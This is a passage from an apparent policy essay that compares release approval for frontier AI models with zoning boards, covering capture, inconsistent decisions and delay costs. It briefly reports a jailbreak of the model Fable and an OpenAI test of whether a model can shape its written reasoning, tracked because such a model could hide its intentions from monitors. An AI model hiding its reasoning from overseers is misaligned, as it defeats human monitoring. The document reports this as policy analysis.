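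Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing a model's weights is a substantial modification, so the developer would have to reassess the risk and publish a new report, which could also appear on the day of release. Only a very large developer would have a verifier with constant access to its records, and the verifier would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary. A start-up that had spent $2 billion on AI would have an annual audit but no verifier, and officials might not learn of the danger until thousands of people had the weights.

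One remedy would combine Warner's 21 days of access with the FRONTIER Act's emergency power. Every developer would have to give officials the model three weeks before release. The release would go forward unless officials found a danger and justified an order against it. This is still not prior approval, because the model goes out if officials are slow or unsure. If the release proved to be a mistake, officials could correct it only for a hosted model, so the case for requiring approval is much stronger for open weights than for models a company runs on its own machines.

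Castro would answer that foreign developers will publish open weights whatever Congress does, so an American approval requirement would burden American companies without keeping dangerous models from attackers. This is a good reason to doubt that approval could permanently stop a hacking tool from spreading. It is a weaker objection to a delay of a few months, which would give hospitals and power companies time to repair the flaws the tool could exploit. Anthropic voluntarily gave some defenders that time when it limited Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing in April 2026, but SB 53 would not have required it to.

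## Whether established companies would capture the board

A delay that gives hospitals time to repair their software also gives the applicant's competitors a few months without a new rival. Capture occurs when a group with a stake in a public decision-maker's choices steers them. Researchers have looked for capture in zoning for half a century and still disagree about which group is in control.

### Developers or homeowners

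In 1976 the sociologist Harvey Molotch described the American city as a "growth machine". Landowners, developers, banks and local newspapers all earn more as a city grows, so they back politicians who favour building. Residents put up with the traffic, but each loses too little to organise against it.

The economist William Fischel thinks that homeowners often win instead. A house is most of a typical owner's wealth, and no insurer will cover a fall in its price caused by development next door. Owners, whom Fischel calls homevoters, therefore protect the price by voting in local elections and attending hearings. Fischel (2016) dates their rise to the 1970s, when inflation and tax privileges made houses an investment that owners expected to grow in value. Homeowners then adapted the arguments of the new environmental movement to resist building, which weakened the growth machine.

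City Observatory, an urban policy website, points out that one of the two accounts suggests laws on development should be stricter, and the other suggests they should be looser.

*Urban Land-Use Regulation* (Been, Madar and McDonnell, 2014) found that homeowners had more influence over rezoning in New York City than scholars, policymakers and judges had assumed. It studied more than 200,000 lots that the city's planning commission considered for rezoning between 2002 and 2009. Scholars had mostly expected developers and their allies (the "growth machine") to dominate land-use decisions in cities, and homeowners ("homevoters") to dominate them in suburbs. New York seemed likely to fit that pattern because most of its residents rent and its real estate industry is powerful.

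Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, studied who speaks at planning and zoning board hearings. Massachusetts requires public bodies to keep detailed minutes, and most towns around Boston record each speaker's name and address. They collected minutes from 97 cities and towns from 2015 to 2017 and matched thousands of people who spoke about projects with more than one home to the state's voter file. Speakers were older than other voters and more likely to be men, homeowners, longtime residents and regular voters in local elections.

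Almost two-thirds of the speakers opposed new housing, and only about 15% supported it. A sizeable minority of speakers, especially opponents, came to several meetings. The wider public was much more supportive. In 2010, Massachusetts voted about 58% to 42% to keep a law that helps developers of affordable homes get past local zoning.

Einstein and her colleagues explain the imbalance by who gains and who loses. People who live beside a proposed block of flats know about it and expect to lose something from it, while most of its future residents don't know about it yet and many can't vote in the town.

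The minutes record who spoke, but those people did not necessarily get the decision they wanted. The case study of piecemeal zoning changes found that boards usually approve minor requests unless local people object. Boards therefore seem to side with whoever turns up, which for a small request is often only the applicant.

Making the board's hearings easier to attend may not do much to change who speaks at them. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (Martin and Venugopal, 2026) found that when local governments stopped letting people take part remotely, fewer people spoke, but the mix of speakers did not clearly change.

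How officials are elected also affects their decisions. *The Supply–Equity Trade-Off* (Hankinson and Magazinnik, 2023) studied Californian cities that switched from electing councillors citywide to electing one from each district. After the switch, cities allowed less new multi-family housing, because each councillor now answered to the people who would live beside it. The cities also stopped putting a disproportionate share of that housing in minority neighbourhoods, whose residents citywide councils had been able to ignore.

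### A bribe in Boston

Sometimes the influence is criminal. In September 2019 John Lynch, an official in Boston's planning agency, pleaded guilty to taking a $50,000 bribe from a developer who wanted the city's zoning board to extend a permit. The extension would raise the sale price of a property by about half a million dollars. Lynch pressed a board member to vote for it, and the board approved it. A federal judge sentenced Lynch to 40 months in prison. The board member, who worked in real estate, resigned, and prosecutors charged nobody on the board.

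The developer had a reason to bribe Lynch only because the extension depended on a vote instead of being guaranteed by the code. We can't tell from one case how common bribery is. The members of a national AI board would attract far more scrutiny than Boston's, but their votes would also be worth far more than half a million dollars.

Another weakness of Boston's board was that state law reserved seats for people nominated by the building and real estate trades, presumably for their expertise. An AI board would have trouble avoiding the same problem, because the people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that make them, have worked there, or hope to. Two Silicon Valley figures, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were key architects of the Trump administration's AI policy, according to Axios. By mid-June Sacks had stepped back from daily work and Krishnan was preparing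 to leave.

### Rivals in place of neighbours

A company whose AI model sells better while a competitor's newer model waits for approval has a reason to object to the newer one. Homeowners have the same reason to object to new flats if a shortage of flats raises the value of their houses.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model would take $10 million a day in sales from a competitor. An 18-day hold, as long as the one on Fable, would be worth $180 million to that competitor. Hiring experts to find a weakness in the new model and report it to the board might cost $1 million. The report could be accurate and useful to the public, so a board could not simply disregard evidence from rivals. Amazon, whose researchers found the Fable jailbreak, sells its own models, but as a large investor in Anthropic it had good reason to want Fable on the market.

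Most people whom a dangerous model could hurt would not attend the hearing. Like Molotch's residents, each faces a small chance of harm, and few would follow the board's calendar. Advocacy groups and hospital managers might speak for them, but a developer with billions of dollars at stake would hire more lawyers and engineers than those groups and managers combined.

The developer would also appear before the board repeatedly. In 1974 the law professor Marc Galanter observed that frequent litigants, whom he called repeat players, have advantages over people who go to court once. They know the officials, they can spread the cost of expertise over many cases, and they can give way in one case to get a better rule for the next. The baker who wants her side wall closer to the boundary will probably never see the zoning board again, whereas a board that reviewed every version of Fable would have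 seen Anthropic three times in six months.

An agency can also come to depend on the companies it reviews. The staff and computing power that Anthropic promised the government after the Fable dispute would improve the tests, but the testers would risk losing both if they fell out with the company.

Zoning offers a model for two kinds of capture, and a leading AI company could benefit from both. When it applied to release its own model, it would have the money, expertise and receptive audience that Molotch's property developers have. When a newcomer applied, the established company would be more like Fischel's homeowners, with a valuable asset to protect and a hearing at which to object. Fixing one problem can worsen the other, because a stricter review burdens the established company's next release but also gives it more grounds for objecting to a newcomer's.

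A national board would answer to the whole country, much as a citywide council answers to the whole city. Hankinson and Magazinnik found that citywide councils approved more and left the costs with people who had little influence, which suggests a national board would be prone to do the same. A board with seats for particular interests, such as hospitals or software maintainers, would hear from those people but might approve less.

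The companies want different things, however, which makes capture by the industry as a whole less likely. Gao (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Google has proposed an independent body, backed by industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits of frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether officials should be able to stop a release. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia belong to an alliance that defends open weights and warns that early restrictions would hand the market to a few closed developers. Each camp would have an incentive to expose a board that favoured another, if it could find out what the board had done.

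### Who saw the framework

In 2026 it was hard to find out which companies were included in the White House's discussions of its review framework, but probably a few small ones were and most were not. The companies briefed on 4 August included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Gao counted more than ten in all. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also mentions a variety of smaller companies, while a source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) said only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from these discussions.

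Reporters disagree about how much the big developers shaped the text. Axios had reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. But those three and Meta had not seen any details by the morning of the briefing, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. If they saw only an outline, they had less influence over the rules than critics suppose.

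Nvidia may have benefited from its access to the administration. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Commerce Secretary Lutnick the week before the briefing, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework exempted open models, which Huang publicly champions. The timing doesn't prove that he won the exemption, but few start-up founders could have made their case to the president that week.

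Some developers of open models were still unhappy with the exemption. Nolan reported that they did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, and that some feared customers would move to closed models that appeared to have government approval. Companies outside the briefing had to decide whether to join a review whose terms they could not read, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that some might stay out for that reason. At the briefing, officials told the companies that they were keeping the framework private but planned a public event later that month to promote it.

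On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for security, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models.

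Another group, the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, had already sued for the framework on 1 September, after requesting it in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records with some exceptions. The administration reached an agreement with the group in September but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

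The government did have to list what it was withholding, and the list is informative. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes 30 records totalling 60 pages:

- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft, from May, of an executive order on AI security;
- 28 messages to AI developers, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners that officials had cleared to use a covered model before its release.

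The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were still clearing partners nearly seven weeks after the date on the framework. This supports critics who think case-by-case approval continued past the June emergency. The government argues that disclosing the names would harm national security and reveal the developers' confidential customer lists. A customer list is a real trade secret, but without the names, a rejected company cannot tell whether officials cleared a similar competitor, and neither can a judge or a reporter.

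All this shows unequal access, which is a condition for capture but not proof of it. The best evidence against capture is that in June, officials restricted the leading products of two of the best-connected developers. Established companies might still have gained in the long run if the same restrictions would ruin a smaller company, but nobody designed the June orders for their benefit.

### Approval as a political weapon

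The June orders point to the opposite danger, that officials will use approval to control the companies. Capture and control can also happen together, when a company does what officials want and receives favourable treatment in return.

The administration had already clashed with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. Since February the Defense Department has been trying to label the company a "supply chain risk", and the two have fought over the label in federal court. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified military work a day after the government moved against Anthropic for trying to negotiate terms. The Center thinks OpenAI also had the Fable shutdown in mind when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6.

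The Center describes two hypothetical abuses. An administration could clear the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. Or a president could delay one company's model while approving a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. The Center also concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have taken it. But because the criteria are secret, outsiders couldn't tell a legitimate order from a vindictive one.

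Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that this administration deserves no benefit of the doubt, because it has played companies off against one another for favourable treatment and retaliated against AI developers that set limits on the use of their technology. Allen's organisation is suing the government, so he is not neutral, but others describe the same pressure. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gao that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in its model.

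The companies have a strong legal position on paper. The June order cites no statute that would support mandatory permits, and a writer for Just Security, a law and policy journal, expected the courts to block any attempt to impose permits without such a statute. But courts can only rule if somebody sues. The baker can sue her zoning board at little risk because she has no other business before it, while a frontier developer that sues over one model will need the same officials' goodwill for the next. The developer therefore has a reason to accept a condition that a court would probably strike down.

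The courts have dealt with a similar problem in zoning. In 1987 the Supreme Court considered a California agency's decision to let a couple replace their beach house with a bigger one only if they allowed the public to walk across their land. The agency said the bigger house would block the view of the sea from the road. The court ruled that a condition must serve the same purpose that would have justified refusing the permit, and a path along the beach did nothing to preserve the view. In 1994 it added that an agency's demands must be roughly proportional to the project's impact.

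These rulings protect property in land and might not cover a model release, but a legislature could write the same two tests into an AI law. Anthropic's promise of early access for government testers would probably pass, because testing addresses the danger that led officials to act. A demand that a model stop criticising the president would fail, as would a demand that the developer sell to a favoured agency at a discount. But the tests would work only if officials had to put their conditions in writing.

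### Captured rules and captured licences

Defenders of a board can reply that companies also capture published standards and licences. The history of other regulators gives them plenty of support.

The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, writes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members were due to vote on allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, as an alternative to steel. Steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and travel. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued under antitrust law and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the judgment in 1988. Under Senator Cantwell's proposal, a federal institute would develop AI standards without a vote of members, so companies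 could not recruit voters to change the outcome, but the institute would still need the companies' engineers to help write the standards.

Licensing has a similar record. In North Carolina, practising dentists held six of the eight seats on the state's dental board, and other dentists elected them. When dentists complained that salons and kiosks were whitening teeth more cheaply, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that being created by the state did not by itself make the board immune from antitrust law.

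Several proposals for licensing AI draw on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees. In 2020, House committee investigators reported that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts at Boeing's request. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did this work for the agency said they saw potential undue pressure. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would not be the developer's employees, but the developer would choose and pay them.

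An AI company can also shape a published standard before officials write it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants California, New York and Illinois to pass similar safety laws and Congress to then adopt their shared provisions as the national rule, according to Gao. But OpenAI would have to persuade lawmakers in all three states before Congress voted, and its opponents could follow every draft.

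The cases suggest that damage from a captured rule is easier to find than damage from captured discretion, though they do not show that rules are harder to capture. The plastic company knew the vote count and the code's wording, and the dental board had put its orders in letters. That evidence let injured competitors or enforcers bring a case. A board that decides releases individually could leave similar evidence if it published its reasons, but it could also favour a company through small, unexplained differences in timing and conditions that no rival could document. However, a captured rule binds every company until somebody changes it, while a captured decision usually affects one product.

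The antitrust remedy would also be weaker against a national AI board. The dental board was a state agency controlled by people who competed in the market it regulated. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law does not apply to the US Postal Service because it is part of the federal government, and a federal AI board would probably have the same protection. A rival would have to rely on administrative law instead, which offers little help against most export controls.

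## Whether like cases would be decided alike

A board can treat similar applicants differently even if nobody has captured it. Its members may disagree, feel sorry for one applicant, or forget their earlier decisions. Lawyers have checked zoning boards for this inconsistency by reading the files and comparing each decision with the legal test and the board's other decisions.

### Seventeen months in Lexington

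*The Zoning Board of Adjustment* (Dukeminier and Stapleton, 1962) covers the board of Lexington, Kentucky, from January 1960 to May 1961. The board had five unpaid members and heard 167 cases, usually ten to twelve in one afternoon a month. Kentucky's hardship tests were close to New York's. They also barred a variance if the problem was so common that a general rule could deal with it.

The board received 51 requests to relax dimensional limits, not counting those for signs, and granted 44. The applications and minutes supported a finding of legal hardship in at most 20. Many applicants simply wrote that they wanted more living space, that the variance would be profitable, or that other buildings nearby broke the rules too. The minutes may have left out better evidence from the hearings, but the researchers and their students had watched the board for years and thought this unlikely in many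 cases.

Four owners had put up carports without permits, too close to the side boundary. In April 1960 the board let the first keep his. In May it ordered the second, two doors down, to demolish his, and in August it refused the third. It refused the fourth in October, then let that carport stay as a "temporary use" the following April. Dukeminier and Stapleton found nothing in the record to distinguish the lots.

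Two other applicants had lost land to the state, which had paid them for it. Joe Hall wanted to move his house onto his remaining land, which was too small for a house under the code, and the board allowed it. Rector Allen wanted to move his petrol pumps forward a few feet so that cars could park on both sides. The board refused because the state had already compensated him, although the state had compensated Hall too.

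The board reheard 14 cases, usually because the applicant alleged new facts, and in 10 of them it granted the request it had earlier refused.

The sharpest change came in sign cases. Between January and September 1960 the board granted three of 14 requests for signs that broke the code. Then one member left, and over the next nine months the board granted 26 of 28. The city's professional planners had recommended granting only three of those 28.

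In December 1959 the board refused a drive-in restaurant a free-standing sign, but in September 1960 it approved the sign on much the same evidence. The vote was three to two, so a single vote could have made the difference. Approvals also led to further approvals. A druggist in the same shopping centre asked for the same right as the restaurant and got it. Along one main road, applicants could point to rows of illegal-looking signs that the board had allowed.

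The board treated requests for filling-station signs alike, but it did so by almost always granting them, even when the circumstances differed. In 1954 it let a Standard Oil station put a sign two feet from the property line instead of the required twelve. It had a good reason, since half of the road was still unbuilt and the sign stood 42 feet from the pavement. The board then granted all 21 similar requests that followed, though the planners found that only two shared the original circumstances. When it finally refused Standard Oil another sign in May 1960, the company's lawyer argued that years of approvals had created a rule, which the board could change only by announcing the change in advance. The board reversed its refusal and announced that it would enforce the code from then on, but it granted the next nine filling-station requests.

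Like cases were decided alike here, but nearly all the decisions were legally wrong. An AI board that followed its own precedents could make the same mistake if it approved one unusual release for good reasons and later applicants cited only the approval.

Dukeminier and Stapleton put much of the blame on the legal tests, which they thought no longer met the needs of a modern city. Other critics were harsher about the boards. In the subtitle of *The Zoning Variance Power* (1969), Shapiro called the power "constructive in theory, destructive in practice." Walter Blucher, an experienced planner, guessed in the 1950s that half of American boards' rulings were probably illegal. Lexington's practice had improved by 2008, though some problems remained. More recently, Infranca and Farr found that Boston's board still paid little attention to the tests.

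### What a high grant rate means

The North Carolina sample is much larger than Lexington's. Owens and Brueggemann surveyed the officials who work with the boards instead of reading the files, so their figures on how the boards decide are the officials' opinions. The Lexington figures for meeting the test come from the written record.

| Place and type of request | Requests | Granted | Did the requests meet the legal test? |
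|---|---|---|---|
| Lexington, forbidden uses, 1960–61 | 12 | 3 (25%) | None of the three granted, on the record |
| Lexington, dimensions except signs, 1960–61 | 51 | 44 (86%) | At most 20 |
| Lexington, signs, before the change of member | 14 | 3 (21%) | No applicant tried to meet every part |
| Lexington, signs, after the change of member | 28 | 26 (93%) | No applicant tried to meet every part |
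| North Carolina, all variances, one year | 1,806 | 1,295 (72%) | Officials in 79% of places said boards frequently, almost always or always followed it |

A high grant rate can be a sign of sensible selection. In North Carolina, 48% of local governments told prospective applicants how likely they were to succeed, and 66% suggested alternatives to a variance. People with weak cases who take this advice never appear in the statistics. Many requests are also for small changes that seldom hurt anyone, like the baker's side wall.

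It can also mean that nobody enforces the rule, as with Lexington's signs. The rate looks the same either way, so a researcher has to compare the decisions with the test or with an independent opinion. In Lexington, the planners' recommendations served as the independent opinion, and the board departed from them in most of the sign cases.

About 70% of the North Carolina officials also said that neighbours who came to support a variance improved its chances, and 67% said that opponents reduced them. Where staff made recommendations, 82% of officials said the board followed them frequently or more often. Nearly half said the board followed advice to approve more readily than advice to refuse. Only 31% thought that having a lawyer helped, and 67% saw no effect.

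In towns with more than 10,000 people, 62% of officials said that sympathy for an applicant at least occasionally led the board to grant a variance that did not meet the test, compared with 19% in places with fewer than 500 people. Courts have traditionally told boards to consider the land and ignore the owner's troubles.

Some of these influences are legitimate. A neighbour may know that a lot floods, and planners may have measured the flooding. But if two owners ask to build the same kind of side wall and only one has a neighbour who dislikes him, that dislike can change the board's decision. A rival or a hostile agency could have the same effect on a decision about an AI release.

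Training made little difference to how often boards granted requests. Boards whose members had recent training granted 70%, and boards without it granted 72%. Applicants and opponents appealed only 48 of the 1,806 cases to court. Of the 17 appeals that courts decided that year, judges upheld the board in ten.

### How often identical applicants would get different answers

Suppose a board receives identical applications and grants a share *p* of them at random. Two applicants get different answers with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Either the first wins and the second loses, or the reverse, and each outcome has probability *p*(1 − *p*).

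If the board grants 75% of applications, the chance of a split between two like cases is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%. At North Carolina's 72% grant rate, it would be about 40%. The chance peaks at 50% when the board grants half of all applications, and falls to zero when it grants all or none.

Equal treatment becomes less likely as the number of applicants grows. If four developers submitted identical models to a board that granted 75% of applications at random, the chance that all four would get the same answer would be 0.75⁴ + 0.25⁴, or 32%. In the other 68% of cases, at least one company would be selling a product that the board had refused to let a rival sell.

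No real board decides wholly at random. A board that granted the safest three quarters of its applications and refused the rest would also have a grant rate of 75%, but it would always give identical applications the same answer. Suppose instead that a board always grants the half of its applications that are clearly acceptable and decides each of the others as if by coin toss. It would still grant 75%, but two identical applications from the doubtful half would get different answers 50% of the time, which makes 25% across all applications.

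A board that grants 75% of applications and does not change its habits would give two identical applicants different answers at most 37.5% of the time. The rate can be higher if the board's habits change. If Lexington's board had decided sign cases at random, using its grant rates from before and after a change of member, identical applicants from the two periods would have received different answers about 75% of the time. AI reviews in the United States could have a similar problem, because responsibility for leading them has moved between several agencies since April 2026.

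### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Officials treated Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 alike in the sense that both were approved, and the public could use both by the second week of July. But the terms were very different. Fable spent 18 days under an export order, while GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in a preview for approved customers.

Different terms would be fair if the models posed different risks, and in some respects they did. Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) found Sol, OpenAI's flagship, competitive with the older Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark while using about a third as much output. OpenAI judged Sol better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out an attack from start to finish. If the safeguards on both products failed completely, Fable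 would probably be more dangerous.

Fable was also already public when officials learned of the Amazon researchers' jailbreak. OpenAI had spent weeks looking for weaknesses in its own safeguards and still had time to fix them before anyone outside the company could use its model. One would expect officials who were following the risk to respond more harshly to Fable.

The evidence that triggered the order suggests the opposite. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

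The Commerce Department issued no similar order against GPT-5.5. If officials were worried about what the Amazon researchers had actually obtained, they treated like cases differently. They may instead have worried that a small hole in Fable's safeguards would lead to a bigger one, with Mythos-level abilities behind it. GPT-5.5 had no such abilities, so that worry would make the difference fair. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Outsiders cannot tell from the letter which worry led to the order.

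The form of the restrictions did not follow risk closely either. On paper, the Fable order let all American citizens, including criminals, keep using the model but barred foreigners who defend hospitals. The limit on GPT-5.6 admitted only about 20 organisations, so the tighter rule applied to the model that its developer considered less alarming. In practice Fable's users lost more, because Anthropic had to shut off everyone. The export controls sorted users by nationality and the request to OpenAI sorted them by name, rather than by how much harm they could do.

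Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the request to OpenAI also covered all three versions of GPT-5.6. The middle version, Terra, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.5, which was on sale without any such limit. Officials had some reason to hold back all three, since OpenAI had rated each high for hacking risk. A reviewer who assessed each version separately might still have allowed the smallest, Luna, to be released first.

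By 26 June officials were also treating two quite different products alike. They let approved organisations use both Mythos 5, which has few safeguards, and GPT-5.6, which has many. A list of trusted users can justify this, because safeguards matter less when users are trustworthy.

A proper comparison would cover more than hacking. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, for example, highlights OpenAI's test result that Sol could shape its written reasoning as instructed in 1.3% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI tracks this because a model that controls its reasoning well could hide its intentions from people who monitor it. The government has not published any finding on whether this mattered to the review, or on how Fable compares.

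Differences other than risk could also explain the outcome. OpenAI had consulted officials before launch, while Anthropic was already in dispute with them over military uses. Officials also had two more weeks to work out what they wanted before they dealt with GPT-5.6. With only two cases that differ in so many ways, the outcomes are consistent with careful review, retaliation or improvisation. Anthropic afterwards asked for rules that apply equally to every frontier developer.

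### Too few cases to count

Dukeminier and Stapleton could compare carport cases because Lexington's board decided 167 cases in 17 months. A national AI board would have far fewer to compare. Suppose it approved 80% of applications from established companies and 60% of equally safe ones from newcomers. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 80 decisions from each group. If the board decided 30 applications a year, split evenly between the groups, that would take more than five years. By then the first models would be long out of date, and one that seemed alarming in the first year might seem harmless compared with the rest.

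There are more customers than models, and many customers are similar. Two regional hospitals that want the same tool for the same purpose are a much better test of consistency than Fable and GPT-5.6. Constantin (2026) says in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that in July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Those decisions could show within months whether officials were treating similar organisations alike, but only to someone who could see the refusals as well as the approvals.

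With only 30 releases a year, an AI board could spend weeks on each and explain in writing how it differed from the last one. In North Carolina, most boards spent between 15 minutes and an hour on a variance, including the vote. In Lexington, the minutes usually gave each case a short paragraph and very seldom recorded the board's reasons. An AI board's decision on Fable could have set out in a few pages which ability worried officials, whether GPT-5.5 had it too, and why Fable had to come off the market while GPT-5.5 stayed on sale.

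## What delay would cost

A board that spends weeks on each release can give better reasons for its decisions, but customers cannot use the model while they wait. The best measurements of the cost of such waits come from housing in Los Angeles, where the city approves some apartment blocks by right and others at its discretion. Builders there pay both for the wait itself and for not knowing how long it will last, two costs that people tend to conflate when they complain about slow permits.

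### Two routes to the same permit

By-right projects are usually smaller than discretionary ones, so a simple comparison of approval times might show only that small buildings are approved faster. In Los Angeles, a project with 50 or more homes normally needs a discretionary review, and smaller projects often go through one too. *By-Right Approvals* (2023), an article from California YIMBY, a group that campaigns for more housing, reports that from 2014 to 2016 the city approved by right only 6% of the homes in projects of five or more.

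Voters changed this in 2016 with a measure that led to the Transit Oriented Communities programme. The programme lets developers near public transport build extra homes with less parking, and counts only a project's "base" number of homes, before the extra ones, towards the limit of 50. Some large buildings could therefore get by-right approval while others of the same size went through a review.

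Michael Manville, Paavo Monkkonen, Nolan Gray and Shane Phillips of UCLA used this overlap in *Does Discretion Delay Development?* They measured the time from application to permit for 352 apartment projects permitted between January 2018 and March 2020. The median times below come from Manville, Gray and Phillips's earlier summary of the work in *By Transit, By-Right* (2022), and the project counts come from the American Planning Association's *Discretionary vs. By-Right Approval*.

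| Route | Projects | Median days to a permit |
|---|---|---|
| By right, transit programme | 40 | 434 |
| Discretionary, transit programme | 50 | 487 |
| By right, outside the programme | 84 | 492 |
| Discretionary, outside the programme | 178 | 731 |

In the final version, by-right projects received permits 28% faster than discretionary ones, after the researchers controlled for project size, parking and neighbourhood. The gap was 60 days within the programme and 248 days outside it. By-right times were also more predictable, with a standard deviation 56 days smaller within the programme and 196 days smaller outside it.

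Developers partly chose their own route, and those with simple plans may have favoured the by-right one, so some of the gap probably comes from differences between the projects, not from the approval process. The researchers acknowledge this bias. Their sample also includes only projects that got a permit, so it leaves out any project whose builder gave up during a review.

In the table's two middle rows, discretionary projects within the programme took about as long as by-right projects outside it. After controls, both were 27% faster than ordinary discretionary projects. The programme streamlined the review and offered builders a set menu of terms, which seems to have removed much of the delay even where officials kept their discretion. Even the fastest route took a median of more than 14 months, because by-right projects also have to pass technical checks.

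### Waiting and not knowing

*Development Approval Timelines, Approval Uncertainty, and New Housing Supply* (Gabriel and Kung, 2024) covers all 2,677 multi-family projects that received a Los Angeles permit between January 2010 and November 2022 and were either finished or still under way. On average, approval took 652 days and construction took 863. By-right projects were approved 197 days faster than similar projects.

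Approval took 308 days or less for a quarter of projects and more than 872 days for another quarter. The projects' size, type and required approvals explained only about 26% of the variation in total development time. A builder who knows the site and the local politics could probably predict that time somewhat better, but not precisely.

Gabriel and Kung use a simple model to show why both things matter. Suppose a builder spends *c* dollars a year on a project, finishes it after *x* years and sells it for *p*. If money loses value with time at a rate *r*, the project is worth this much today:

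*p*e^(−*rx*) − (*c*/*r*)(1 − e^(−*rx*))

Delay lowers a project's value because the sale price is discounted more the later it arrives, and because running costs grow with every month of waiting. In an invented example, a building that will sell for $10 million in three years and costs $1 million a year until then is worth $4.8 million today at a 10% discount rate. If it takes four years, the same building is worth $3.4 million, or 29% less.

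Builders do not know *x* when they start. If they dislike risk, the value to them is roughly

*p* − *rK* × (average of *x*) − *γr*²*K*² × (variance of *x*)

where *K* is *p* + *c*/*r* and *γ* measures how much they dislike risk. The first deduction is the cost of waiting and the second is the cost of not knowing. A builder who is indifferent to risk has a *γ* of zero and pays only the first.

Gabriel and Kung then estimated what would happen if the city cut the average approval time, its unpredictability, or both by a quarter.

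| A 25% cut in | Extra homes finished, from projects already started | Extra projects started |
|---|---|---|
| The average approval time | 10.3% | 11.4% |
| The spread of approval times | 2.2% | 8.5% |
| Both | 11.9% | 20.9% |

Uncertainty about the wait hardly affects projects already under way, because shorter waits for some offset longer waits for others. But it matters almost as much as the average wait to a builder deciding whether to start. Counting both effects, Gabriel and Kung conclude that the city would have finished 33% more homes over the period. Multiplying the two effects together, as they describe, would give about 35%.

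The column on homes finished is more reliable because it is calculated by moving the approval dates of existing projects. The column on projects started depends on comparing the city's 15 council districts over time, and districts with slow approvals may also deter builders for other reasons. Gabriel and Kung also warn that opponents might respond to quicker approvals by delaying projects during construction.

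### What builders pay to skip the process

In Los Angeles County, some landowners obtain every permit for a building and then sell the land with the permits attached, so the buyer can start work at once. *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?* (Soltas and Gruber, 2026) uses these sales to estimate the cost of permitting.

The study used property listings from 1995 to 2024, with a language model reading each agent's description to determine whether the permits were ready. People checked about 7,400 of the model's answers. Because land with permits might be better land to begin with, the study used lots listed more than once and compared price changes on lots that gained permits with changes on lots that remained without them.

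Permits raised the price of vacant land by 50%, or about $48 per square foot and typically about $770,000 per property. About 35% of similar projects without permits were complete four years after the sale, and the share was 8 to 12 percentage points higher for projects on land with permits.

Soltas and Gruber divide the premium into "pure wait", which covers delay and the risk that the project never gets finished, and "capitalized hassle", which covers the work of getting approval. At a 10% discount rate, pure wait alone would justify a premium of 27% or 45%, depending on which differences between projects they control for. That is somewhere between half and nine tenths of the total, and they put it at about half.

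They looked separately at uncertainty about the site, such as hidden pollution. The premium was higher in neighbourhoods with a greater risk of lead contamination, and they calculated that resolving this kind of uncertainty could explain at most 40% of the premium. This share overlaps with the others, so it cannot be added to them.

The premium covers the whole permitting process, including technical checks that by-right projects must also pass, so it overstates the cost of discretion alone. But it may understate the cost of permitting as a whole, because the buyer gets approval for one exact set of plans and must restart the process to build anything else. Most sellers appear to be specialists who buy raw land, get the permits and resell it. This spares the builder the wait, but the land stays empty for about as long.

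### Thirteen days out of ninety

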